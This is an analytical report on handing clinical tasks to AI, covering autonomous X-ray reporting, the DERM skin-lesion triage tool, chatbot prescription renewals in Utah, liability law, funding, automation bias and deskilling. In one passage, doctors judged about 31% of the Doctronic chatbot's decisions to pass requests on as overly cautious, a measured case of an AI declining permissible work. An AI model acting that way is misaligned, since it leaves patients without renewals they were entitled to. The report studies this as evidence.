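Radiologists spend much of their time confirming that chest X-rays are normal, so an AI that could report those X-rays without a radiologist could save a lot of work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that in studies that set the AI's threshold for this role, sensitivity was above 99% but specificity was only 28% to 67%.

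The share of X-rays an AI can clear also depends on the patients. In a Danish study, only about 28% of the X-rays were normal, and the AI had a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 28.0%. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, tested similar software on 522 X-rays, of which 458 (88%) were normal. It flagged 62 of the 64 abnormal ones and cleared 346 of the normal ones. If each AI's accuracy carried over to the other group of patients, the shares cleared would be:

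| Patients | Danish AI and threshold | Kumar's AI and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Danish study (28% normal) | 8% | 23% |
| Kumar's study (88% normal) | 25% | 67% |

Using the Danish AI on healthier patients would help about as much as replacing it with the other AI at its looser threshold. At that threshold, the other AI would clear about 22 abnormal X-rays per 1,000 among the Danish patients, compared with about four per 1,000 in the group Kumar and colleagues studied. A hospital might reasonably let an AI clear X-rays requested by GPs but not those of inpatients.

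The AI could not issue a report by itself in either study. Oxipit's software has European approval to report X-rays with no abnormality autonomously. UK law still requires a human to sign every report, according to Nash and colleagues.

### Accuracy, scope and knowing when to defer

A model can be very accurate at its own task and still be unsafe to use unsupervised, because the patient may have a problem it was not built to detect. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* tested a product that scores chest X-rays for ten abnormalities. The product is not designed to recognise normal X-rays, so the researchers calculated "normality" as 100 minus the highest of the ten scores. An X-ray whose only abnormality is outside those ten could therefore score as normal, and better detection of the ten would not fix that.

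A correct report of a normal X-ray may not be enough to decide what the patient needs. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan. In LungIMPACT, 33 of the 558 people with lung cancer had X-rays that both the AI and the human called normal. To finish these patients' visits, a model would have to use their symptoms and history as well as the image.

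Safe delegation also requires a way to pass difficult cases to a clinician. Fixed rules can catch some of these, for example by excluding children or rejecting blurred photographs. It is harder to recognise an unusual case that satisfies the rules. Suppose that a model would give harmful advice to 80 of every 1,000 patients. Deferring exactly those 80 would let it safely complete the other 920, but deferring 500 patients at random would still leave about 40 harmful answers among the 500 it completed.

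Scope often limits the image-reading tools now in use as much as accuracy does. DERM, a program that looks for skin cancer, can't assess children, rashes, open ulcers, large lesions, or lesions under a nail or hidden by hair or a tattoo, among other cases. At two English hospitals, DERM couldn't assess about a quarter of referrals because of these exclusions or technical problems. A more accurate version with the same exclusions would not have helped those patients.

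Sometimes the obstacle to handing over a task is a lack of evidence rather than a known weakness in the model. At the same hospitals, only 94 of the lesions with a final diagnosis were on patients with the two darkest of six skin types, and only one of these lesions was a cancer. DERM flagged it, but one case is too few to estimate sensitivity for these patients.

### A better model in the same skin cancer clinics

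English dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year, and about 60% of them are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of the urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, is meant to remove some of the other 94% from dermatologists' queue. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a magnified picture with a smartphone, and DERM classifies the lesion. If all of a patient's lesions look benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway.

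*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde et al., 2023) followed 14,500 cases at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. In April 2022, partway through the study, a new version of the model, DERM, replaced the old one in the same pathways. This is close to an experiment that changes the model while keeping the workflow the same, which most of the research lacks.

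Version B was better than version A at both detecting cancer and recognizing benign lesions. In Birmingham, sensitivity for cancer rose from 96.0% with version A to 98.9% with version B, and specificity for benign lesions rose from 49.4% to 73.4%. In West Suffolk, sensitivity rose from 99.3% to 100% and specificity from 40.7% to 70.1%.

The study also allows a comparison of roles. A dermatologist working with Skin Analytics reviewed every case that DERM would have discharged and sent between 36% and 49% of them on to the hospital anyway. The counts therefore show how many patients left the hospital's queue with this second read, and how many would have left without it:

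| Share of assessed cases leaving the hospital's queue | With second read | If DERM had decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, version A | 17% | 27% |
| Birmingham, version B | 25% | 41% |
| West Suffolk, version A | 9% | 18% |
| West Suffolk, version B | 13% | 25% |

(The paper prints 1,410 as the number of cases version B assessed in West Suffolk, but its percentages and totals fit 1,171, which is used here.)

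In Birmingham, the better model added eight percentage points with a second read and 14 without one. Dropping the second read would have added ten points with version A and 16 with version B. Doing both would have added 24 points, more than the eight and ten combined, because each change increases the gain from the other. The pattern in West Suffolk is similar, though the role matters somewhat more there.

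DERM assessed only about three-quarters of all cases, so the 41% in Birmingham is about 31% of everyone referred. In a saturated service, that would raise output by about 45%, compared with 25% for version A. Both figures assume that DERM decides alone and that the patients it clears would have taken as much dermatologist time as the others.

The second read moves work out of the hospital but doesn't reduce the total. With version B in Birmingham, a dermatologist looked at each of the 3,603 cases at least once, and 588 cases had a second review because the first dermatologist disagreed with DERM. That is 16% more reviews than if the hospital's dermatologists had looked at every case once. With version A, it was 10% more. Version B, the better model, cleared more patients, so the second reader had more decisions to overturn.

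The upgrade probably accounts for only part of the improvement. In Birmingham, 30% of the lesions that version B assessed needed a referral, compared with 38% for version A. If the mix had stayed the same, the share of lesions that DERM classified as benign would have risen by about 17 percentage points instead of 22. Version B was also more likely to clear precancerous lesions, and sensitivity for all lesions that should have been referred fell from 93.4% to 87.4%.

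The accuracy analysis excludes lesions without a final diagnosis. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) published a commentary on the study, and in its reply, *Response*, the DERM team partly conceded a criticism about this kind of attrition but maintained that it did not substantially undermine the results. Some of the team work for Skin Analytics.

Even so, this is better evidence on the value of a stronger model than most specialties have. The Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions used past mammograms, and the trial of two AI scribes in Los Angeles couldn't show that either saved more time than the other. No published trial seems to have randomised clinics to a weaker or a stronger model and counted the patients each clinic saw.

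### Could DERM work without a second read?

The second reader overturned version B in 734 cases, none of which had turned out to be cancer when Thomas and colleagues reported, although some diagnoses may have been pending. With version A, the second reader had caught 12 cancers. This suggests that the improvements in version B had made the second read largely unnecessary.

The later study *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results from the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at an NHS trust in Greater Manchester, starting in November 2024. DERM would have discharged 311 of them. A remote dermatologist agreed in 231 cases and sent the other 80 to the hospital, where four proved to be cancer. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell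 carcinoma, which is more dangerous. Removing the dermatologist's second read would have saved 80 appointments in this group but missed the four cancers, or one for every 20 appointments saved.

Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. But the cancers DERM missed don't show that it fell short of its targets, which were a sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma. A service that accepts those targets accepts that it will miss some cancers, so the disagreement is partly about whether the targets are high enough.

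It is also hard to show that a model meets a high target. In West Suffolk, version B caught all 18 melanomas, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity starts at 82.4%. By the same method, a model would have to catch about 380 melanomas without missing any to show that its sensitivity was at least 99%. A single hospital might need years to collect that many.

Unusable photographs were as much of an obstacle in Manchester as the second read. DERM couldn't use the images of 208 lesions (17%). If it had been able to use them and had cleared those lesions at the same rate as the others, it would have cleared about 63 more. A hospital might get much of that benefit by better training the people who take the pictures.

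DERM's poor record at naming the exact disease matters less. Its label matched the biopsy result in only 28.6% of cases, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists. DERM is designed to report the most serious diagnosis it can't rule out, which is sensible when it is used only to decide who needs to see a doctor. The label could still mislead a dermatologist who took it as a best guess, and Earnshaw and colleagues suggest replacing it with a broad category such as "malignant" or "benign".

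NICE allows NHS services to use DERM, alone or with a second read, for three years while they collect more evidence. A clinician must review the case if the patient has black or brown skin. In March 2026, NICE updated its plan for collecting evidence but left the recommendations unchanged. It still wants to know what share of referrals DERM can assess, and says it is unclear whether the tool would free capacity for patients with other skin diseases.

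### Prescriptions in Utah

Language models can take on tasks that involve questions and answers rather than images. In January 2026, the US state of Utah began a trial of Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions. The trial covers 191 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed and excludes injections and controlled substances. Patients answer the chatbot's questions, and it either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor.

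Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the pilot's first five months. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. In the 28% of cases where Doctronic did not recommend renewal, doctors considered 31% of its decisions overly cautious.

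Out of 1,000 requests, Doctronic would therefore renew 720, including about 22 that neither doctor thought appropriate, and pass 280 on, of which about 87 could have been renewed. With perfect judgment about which requests to pass on, it would renew the 87 but not the 22, completing about 785 instead of 720. These figures come from a small sample reviewed by the company's own doctors.

Doctronic completed no prescription renewals without a doctor, because a doctor had to approve every request in the trial's first phase. That phase was meant to cover 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the company expected to move to automatic renewals soon, but the first phase was still going on in August. In the second phase, doctors will check a 10% sample. The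 Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's official page on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) argues that agreement with doctors doesn't by itself show the tool is safe to use alone. The reviewing doctors judged each renewal from the information Doctronic had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem its questions hadn't covered. The ACP also points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Like the eye examination in Rangpur, an automated renewal may do less than the visit it replaces.

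Utah has since gone further. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year trial in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to adults who have not had them before. A doctor approves each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will issue prescriptions itself and a doctor will review them later the same day. After that, doctors will review a weekly sample. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, but it has not yet shown how patients fare when no doctor checks the prescriptions first.

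### Do general-purpose models change the picture?

The broad models of 2025 and 2026 could weaken the allocation explanation by removing the limit on scope. In Rangpur, doubling the eligible share would have raised output far more than perfect accuracy would. A model that can handle almost any complaint could, in principle, make nearly everyone eligible. If so, narrow models would have caused much of what looks like a problem with how clinics divide the work.

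*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated GPT-4o in Kenyan primary care. Doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda Health's clinicians were using the earlier version of AI Consult. The patients ranged from infants to people over 60, and their complaints from coughs to psychiatric problems. The model's advice fully or mostly addressed the clinical issues in 97% of cases, and 99% of its responses followed local guidelines.

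But 7.8% of the responses contained a recommendation that the reviewers considered potentially harmful, and 2.5% raised a major safety concern. A model can therefore follow the guidelines almost every time and still be too unreliable to act alone. Clinicians didn't provide much protection, since they at least partly adopted this advice in 67 of the 115 cases. The reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

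The reviewers found a severe or life-threatening risk in 9% of the initial notes written by clinicians in the same clinics. This doesn't show that the model would have been safer on its own, because the ratings measure different things and the model relied on a history and examination that a clinician had already done. Newer models may well make fewer harmful suggestions, but we can't tell from the study how many fewer, or whether those models can identify the cases they should leave to a doctor.

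Services that let an AI act alone have also used little of this breadth so far. Doctronic works from a fixed list of drugs, and Nolla's system can choose only among treatments approved in advance. A better general-purpose model would not make more patients eligible unless someone lengthened those lists. The lists are short because nobody has yet shown that longer ones are safe, which is partly a judgment about capability.

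Broader models therefore weaken the claim that better AI would add little. So does the DERM upgrade, which would have contributed nearly as much as removing the second read in Birmingham. But roles would still need to change. If a model could safely complete 30% of a saturated clinic's visits, the clinic would forgo a 43% increase in output by requiring a full specialist review of every case. With a better model that could safely complete 60%, the clinic would forgo a 150% increase.

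## What prevents health services from reallocating tasks to AI?

Besides the software, a clinic that wanted to copy the Rangpur trial would need legal permission to send patients home without a specialist, someone accountable for mistakes, money for the examinations, and staff willing to work differently. Any of these can be missing even when the model is good enough.

### What the law allows

US clinics with no eye specialist can use LumineticsCore, the program from the Rangpur trial, because its authorisation doesn't require a clinician to also interpret the images, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. Hanhart and colleagues report that the FDA cleared a rival, EyeArt, in 2020.

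American radiology still relies on a doctor's decision. Aidoc's First Read drafts chest X-ray reports, but a radiologist keeps final approval, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. The FDA also authorised neuropacs, which looks for patterns of Parkinson's disease and similar conditions in brain scans, but only as a supplement to other tests, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. Federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so an American clinic could not copy the AITIC trial in Córdoba, where nobody read the low-risk mammograms.

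Oxipit's software for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist is the only certified product of its kind in the European Union, according to the company's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025). Even with a certified product, a hospital must follow its own country's rules on who reports an X-ray. Transpara, the model in the Córdoba trial, has no European approval to clear mammograms without a radiologist.

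British law is stricter about images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. The Care Quality Commission, which enforces the rules in England, advises in the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* that only trained humans can be responsible for evaluating such an image, and that AI can support their decision but not replace it. The Service gave developers the same guidance in August 2026. An English hospital therefore can't lawfully use AI to read a mammogram or an X-ray without a trained human evaluating it too.

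This rule still allows some reallocation. The Swedish MASAI arrangement appears compatible with it, because a radiologist reads every mammogram at least once. The MASAI arrangement requires about 34 more reads per 100 women than the Córdoba rule.

The rule also depends on whether imaging uses radiation, rather than on how dangerous a mistake would be. It doesn't cover skin photographs, and NICE allows NHS services to use the software DERM without a second read for some patients. A hospital may therefore let software decide that a suspicious mole isn't a melanoma, but may not let it report a normal wrist X-ray.

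Oxipit suggests that British concerns about autonomous reporting lessen if a radiologist can sign off the AI's report and the hospital has robust quality checks. But a radiologist who examines the image properly before signing still does much of the work of reporting it, and skipping that examination to save time means taking responsibility for a report nobody has checked.

### Who answers for a wrong result?

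The maker of LumineticsCore accepts contractual liability for the program's diagnostic errors. This helps clinics without an eye specialist, since nobody there is qualified to check the result. Hanhart and colleagues call the arrangement exceptional. Most AI companies disclaim liability, which can leave clinicians as "liability sinks", blamed for decisions they had little control over.

In Britain, a group of legal experts called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a statement in July 2026 on how existing law applies to harm from AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's analysis, applies it to medical negligence:

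| What went wrong | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| A clinician used the AI carelessly | The NHS trust is liable as the employer |
| A clinician reasonably relied on a wrong result | The clinician may not have been negligent, but the trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the AI |
| AI built into a scanner was defective | The manufacturer may be liable under product law |
| Stand-alone software was defective | Product law may not apply, because pure software may not count as a product |
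| A clinician didn't use an effective AI | This could itself be negligent |

The second row matters most for delegation and is the least settled. A trust can't pass its duty of care on to a supplier, although it may be able to recover money from the developer afterwards. NHS Resolution, which runs the NHS's indemnity schemes, confirms in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that they cover care involving AI, but there is no relevant case law yet on the standard of care. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the treating organisation far more often than the developer.

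One insurer advises clinicians to check every AI result before making a clinical decision. A hospital that follows this advice for every patient loses most of the time that delegating tasks to AI could save. The advice makes sense for the insurer, which pays for missed diagnoses but gains nothing when a clinic sees more patients.

Doctors outside the state schemes may have less protection. According to White's *Common medicolegal dilemmas healthcare professionals are facing with the use of AI* (2025), Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, helps members with claims involving AI only if a human keeps oversight or the final decision. It doesn't normally cover software failures. A private doctor who wanted an AI to finish cases alone would need other cover, perhaps from the manufacturer.

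Worry about blame can also create work when AI only assists. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) draws on 34 interviews with staff at the five hospital sites in LungIMPACT. Radiographers tended to go along with the AI when it flagged an abnormality, even if they suspected a false alarm, because they would be responsible for a missed cancer. Some staff expected this caution to lead to more CT scans.

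The fear may fade with experience, however. Steel and colleagues found that radiologists in Glasgow were wary of overruling the same software at first but soon became comfortable doing so. They came to see liability as no greater a problem than before.

In 2025, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up the National AI Commission to review the rules for healthcare AI. According to the commission's minutes, its members agreed that unclear liability was a "significant blocker" to adoption. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that current regulation was sufficient. That figure could include both respondents who wanted looser rules and those who wanted stricter ones.

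In its final report, the commission recognised the risk of clinicians becoming liability sinks. But Sarah Townley of Medical Protection complained that the report made no specific recommendation on product liability, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The Law Commission, a separate body, is reviewing whether software should count as a product.

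### Who gains from the freed time?

Since 2021, American clinics have been able to bill for an autonomous eye examination under its own code, 92229. Whether a clinic gains financially from delegating the examination to AI depends on the fee and on whether the clinic can fill the time this frees for the specialist.

Suppose a clinic receives $100 for each specialist visit and $40 for each AI examination, including those that end in a referral. With the Rangpur counts, income from diabetes patients rises 23%, from $112 to $138 per specialist hour, while completed visits rise 39%. The clinic still has to pay for the software, the camera and its operator.

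Without a queue, the same clinic would lose money, because each patient the AI cleared would bring in $40 instead of $100 and nobody would fill the freed appointment. If a primary care office did the AI examination, it would receive the $40 and the eye clinic would lose the whole $100. An eye specialist paid per visit therefore has little reason to support delegation unless other patients are waiting.

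A hospital with a fixed budget receives nothing for extra visits and may have to pay for the treatment they lead to. But it also loses no income when an AI replaces a specialist visit, so it can benefit even if no patients are waiting, provided it then spends less on overtime or temporary staff. If it can't cut that spending, the freed time may shorten waiting lists but won't cover the cost of the AI.

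English hospitals also lack regular funding for some of these tools. Participants in the study by Stavropoulou and colleagues complained that there was no reimbursement mechanism. NICE judged the evidence on AI for chest X-rays too weak for routine use and recommended that hospitals get access through companies, research or non-core NHS funds. A manager would take a risk by reorganising permanent staff around software that might lose its funding.

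### Buying the software and connecting it

NHS England gave 66 hospital trusts £21 million for chest-imaging AI through its AI Diagnostic Fund. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed the programme through interviews, meetings and documents. Hospitals were supposed to start using the software in December 2023, but it was running in only 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025.

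The trusts bought the software through regional networks, and much of the delay came from the contracts. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some selection panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to compare them. Losing companies questioned the decisions, and some brought legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so some chose a lead trust to manage the contract while others left each trust to arrange its own.

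Once installed, the software could move urgent images up the queue, but humans still made all the decisions and were supposed to look at the AI's findings only after making their own assessment. The trusts had spent a year or more preparing for this role, which could not eliminate any human reads.

In a survey in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), 56% of British radiology departments reported that AI had no effect on their workload and 37% that it had increased it, so at most 7% reported a reduction. Part of the extra work is monitoring, because each new tool needs its own system for checking that it still performs well. The college wants a single national system to reduce this work.

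Sometimes the images don't reach the AI. In GEMINI, the Aberdeen breast-screening study, an old coding error ended a mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes without activity, so the images of 4,992 women never went to the AI. That was 29.1% of the women otherwise eligible for the study, about four times as many as the model excluded.

If these women and those the model excluded had still needed two human readers, the largest saving in the study's simulations would have fallen from 44% to about 28% of reads, and a more accurate model would not have restored any of the lost saving.

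The women affected by the fault were similar to the others in age, recall rate and cancer detection rate, so it probably didn't bias the accuracy results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also reports that the AI company recommended recalibrating the model before the study, but governance requirements and a lack of time prevented this. The researchers used thresholds from earlier data instead. At the threshold used in live screening, the AI recommended recalling 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The difference could be due to chance or to a change in the mammography machines' software.

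Connecting AI software to a hospital's systems isn't always difficult. At one of the LungIMPACT sites, a systems designer told Stavropoulou and colleagues that installation had been no harder than most IT projects. The hospital's system only had to store a yes or no for each X-ray and display it in a column. But the researchers couldn't interview staff at two hospitals that had planned to use the software and then dropped out, so they may have missed the worst problems.

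### Staff and their jobs

A new division of labour can also fail because people disagree about whose job something is. Before the Glasgow trial began, the office staff Steel and colleagues interviewed thought phoning patients about urgent CT scans was outside their remit. One of them and some of her team chose not to take part.

Another made about 20 calls, and only one patient asked questions that needed a clinician. Some patients phoned the hospital in alarm, but such calls became less common after the hospital reminded GPs to warn people that they might need a scan straight away. The new arrangement seems to have been workable, though it's hard to be confident because the study included only two members of the office staff.

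The same software can also be much more useful at one hospital than at another. One LungIMPACT site had 13 reporting radiographers and already offered same-day CT scans, so its staff expected the AI to make little difference to the time to diagnosis. A radiologist at another site worried that there weren't enough scanner slots, and that scanning some patients sooner would delay others. Neither hospital therefore had much reason to reorganize its staff's work around the AI.

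### Are the barriers there for a reason?

Some clinicians resist using AI because they doubt the model's capability. Three of the seven radiologists interviewed after the Glasgow rollout had no confidence in the software's ability to detect lung cancer, and one had found several cancers that it missed. Their reluctance to rely on it reflects a reasonable judgment about its capability, even if they remember its mistakes more easily than its successes.

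The Royal College of Radiologists says autonomous AI is not "currently permissible or well-evidenced", and argues that the evidence should be stronger where an AI has more autonomy or more effect on patients. On this view, the law is right to require a human reader, because a service that delegated tasks to AI before looking for evidence would be experimenting on its patients.

Patients also want human oversight. The MHRA's commission heard from more than 12,000 people and found broad support for healthcare AI, provided it was safe, humans oversaw it, and patients knew about it, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Some of their reasons have little to do with accuracy. A man with lung cancer told Stavropoulou and colleagues that he would rather hear bad news from a person than from a machine or a letter. A hospital could respect that wish and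 still let an AI report normal X-rays.

A human check protects patients only if it catches mistakes. The second read of DERM's decisions caught four cancers in Manchester but, as far as was known, none in Birmingham and West Suffolk, which used a newer version. A law that requires the same human check for every model and every kind of patient will prevent harm in some cases but only use up specialists' time in others.

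The commission's main proposal is staged authorisation, similar to a learner driver's licence. A new model would start under close supervision and gain fuller permission as evidence from its use showed it was safe. Monitoring would continue for as long as the model was in service. Pooling results from many hospitals could also supply the large number of melanomas needed to test a model such as DERM.

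The government had not yet responded when the commission published its recommendations in September 2026. Staged authorisation would not address the delays caused by contract disputes or computer sessions that time out, and those delays don't make patients safer.

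## What risks and extra work does reallocation create?

When an AI only advises, a clinician still examines the patient, so the AI can miss disease without the patient coming to harm. If the AI's result can end the visit, a patient whose disease it misses is sent home undiagnosed. Both arrangements occurred in B-PRODUCTIVE, the trial in Rangpur, where the software examined participants on both control and intervention days.

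### Missed disease in Rangpur

Abramoff and colleagues don't report how many people with diabetic eye disease the AI cleared. Its sensitivity and specificity imply that on intervention days it cleared about five of the roughly 83 people with the disease, who then went home without seeing a specialist. By the same estimate, it cleared about seven of 114 on control days, but those seven then saw a specialist.

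The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (90.5% to 97.2%) implies that two to eight people with disease were sent home. This estimate also depends on the reference standard, which in Rangpur was a human grader. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, reports a sensitivity of 87.2% in an earlier trial that tested the software in 900 people against a stricter standard. At that sensitivity, the AI would have missed about 12 people in Rangpur.

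Little of the missed disease seems to have been advanced. The 494 participants on intervention days had an average severity score of 0.949, totaling about 469 points. The 163 who went on to a specialist averaged 2.80, totaling about 456 points. That leaves about 12 points for the 331 people who went home, which would fit five people with moderate disease in both eyes (two points per person). This assumes that the grader scored everybody and didn't miss the same disease as the AI.

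The trial doesn't report how many of the cleared patients had the eye examination that staff advised them to book after three months as a precaution. If they went back to the same specialists, each visit would use up a place that the AI had freed, and the formula for a saturated clinic gives these gains:

| Share of cleared patients who return to the specialists | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
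| A quarter | 26% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 0% |

If the patients went to an optometrist instead, the retina clinic would keep its gain, but the optometrist would take on the extra work. Dropping the precaution avoids that work, but a patient whose disease was missed then waits a year for the next test. That test may miss the disease again if the same software reads a similar picture.

False alarms also create work, as the higher recall rate in AITIC and the wrongly reported nodules in LungIMPACT showed, but a clinician sees those patients and can correct the mistake.

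### Diseases the AI doesn't look for

A specialist examining someone for diabetic eye disease might also notice glaucoma, which the AI in Rangpur would not detect. Glaucoma can damage sight before the patient is aware of it. The trial's eligibility rules reduced the risk of missing other diseases by excluding people with persistent symptoms or poor sight from the AI pathway, but they couldn't exclude people with a disease nobody had noticed yet.

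B-PRODUCTIVE could have measured the problem, because on control days the specialists examined 321 people whom the AI had cleared. Abramoff and colleagues don't report what else the specialists found, so the number of diagnoses missed on intervention days is unknown.

An AI can also mistake a disease outside its scope for one it was built to detect. *AI in the Shadows* tested a retinal AI called Medios on 98 people with cancer. The AI flagged ten of them for diabetic retinopathy, but eight had retinal damage from leukaemia. If a clinic sent all flagged patients to a specialist, the error would probably be caught, but a clinic that acted on the label might manage the patient's diabetes and overlook the leukaemia.

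*Ocular biomarkers*, a paper on incidental findings in retinal photographs, concludes that a complete assessment still needs human experts because the algorithms cover so few diseases. Some newer software covers more, such as UPRETINA, which looks for five conditions, including glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. In *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms*, it detected macular degeneration with 94.9% sensitivity and 94.4% specificity.

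Each condition added to an AI screening test creates more false alarms. If the AI tested for five conditions, each with a specificity of 94.4% and independent errors, a quarter of people with healthy eyes would get at least one false alarm. A clinic that added conditions so that the AI would miss less disease would therefore send fewer people home.

### Does a human check catch the AI's mistakes?

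A service could have a clinician review the AI's decisions, but the clinician may accept its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite evidence against it. This is a risk whenever a person sees the AI's answer before deciding, as with assistive AI, but not in cases that nobody reviews.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made up the suggestions and deliberately made 12 of the 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a screening clinic.

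A missing alert can mislead people too. An eye-tracking study tested ten NHS breast-screening readers, again with AI in an assistive role. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The study used only 60 examinations, chosen to include many AI errors.

Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, another study of assistive use. Inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable when they carried false AI marks, compared with 63% without the marks. Very experienced readers rated the same share as unremarkable either way. Training may not be enough to protect physicians from AI errors. In a trial Sánchez describes, 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, but those given language-model advice containing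 deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice.

People can also be too suspicious of an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI with human radiologists as the first reader, whose marks a second radiologist could accept, dismiss or add to. The second radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a person. That is reassuring, but suspicion can also lead people to overrule the AI when it is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms but also overruled it on some women who were later diagnosed with cancer.

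A service can avoid much of the bias by requiring clinicians to record their own opinion before they see the AI's. This check protects patients best, but it saves the least time because clinicians still have to read the case in full.

### Do clinicians lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where assistive AI highlights possible polyps during the examination. A Polish study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after.

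In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that detection without AI was worse after exposure to AI than before.

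| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Both Norwegian confidence intervals exclude a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller loss. The Polish result may also have other explanations. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the before and after groups had different patients, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

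But the Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish one. The Polish centres were still using AI in other colonoscopies during the second period, while the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped. Perhaps people concentrate less without AI when they are used to having it the rest of the time. Among the less experienced Norwegians, improvement with practice could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after they stopped using AI.

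AI might help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six endoscopists. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy now has a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers maintaining competence as well as initial training.

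All of this research is about assistive AI. Autonomous AI could cause skill loss in a different way, because clinicians would stop doing the delegated task altogether. A hospital that let AI report normal X-rays for ten years might struggle to take the work back if the software failed or the supplier went out of business.

### Harder cases for specialists

On control days in Rangpur, the AI had already cleared 321 (35%) of the 920 diabetes patients the specialists saw. On intervention days, the specialists saw no cleared patients. All three specialists agreed that the AI let them spend their time on appropriate patients, and they kept up their pace.

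It is less clear whether they could do so permanently. Intervention days were mixed with ordinary ones over about four months, so the specialists regularly got a day with the usual share of easy patients. The trial didn't measure fatigue, and its count of specialist hours left out breaks and the time spent on procedures. If the specialists needed longer breaks because their patients were harder, the 40% gain would not account for that time.

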